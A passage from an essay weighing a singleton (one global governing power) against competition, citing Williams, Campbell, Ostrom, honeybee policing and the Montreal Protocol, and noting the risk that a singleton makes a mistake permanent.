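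The argument is right that local protections are fragile when competition is fierce, but having no rivals is also a singleton's greatest weakness. The selection that Williams' rule requires can't improve a singleton, because there is only ever one. A badly run firm can go bankrupt, but no better-run neighbour could replace a singleton, attract its citizens or show them an alternative. Its quality would depend entirely on its design and on the people or machines running it, who would still compete for power inside it, just as Campbell's employees could help their careers at their firm's expense.

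A singleton could also make a mistake permanent. Suppose competition has a 15% chance of ruining the long-run future, and a singleton would remove that risk completely. Creating the singleton would still be the worse choice if it had more than a 15% chance of producing an equally bad and permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate either probability well, and Bostrom treats the question of which policies to adopt now as a separate one.

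Most of the arrangements that have worked best are less centralised. Honeybee workers police each other without orders from the queen, Ostrom's monitors answer to the people they watch, and the Montreal Protocol brought every country into line without a world government. But Ostrom's villagers could exclude outsiders, and the protocol covered only a few gases, which had substitutes. If competition puts pressure on nearly everything people value, many narrow agreements might still leave gaps that only a singleton could close.
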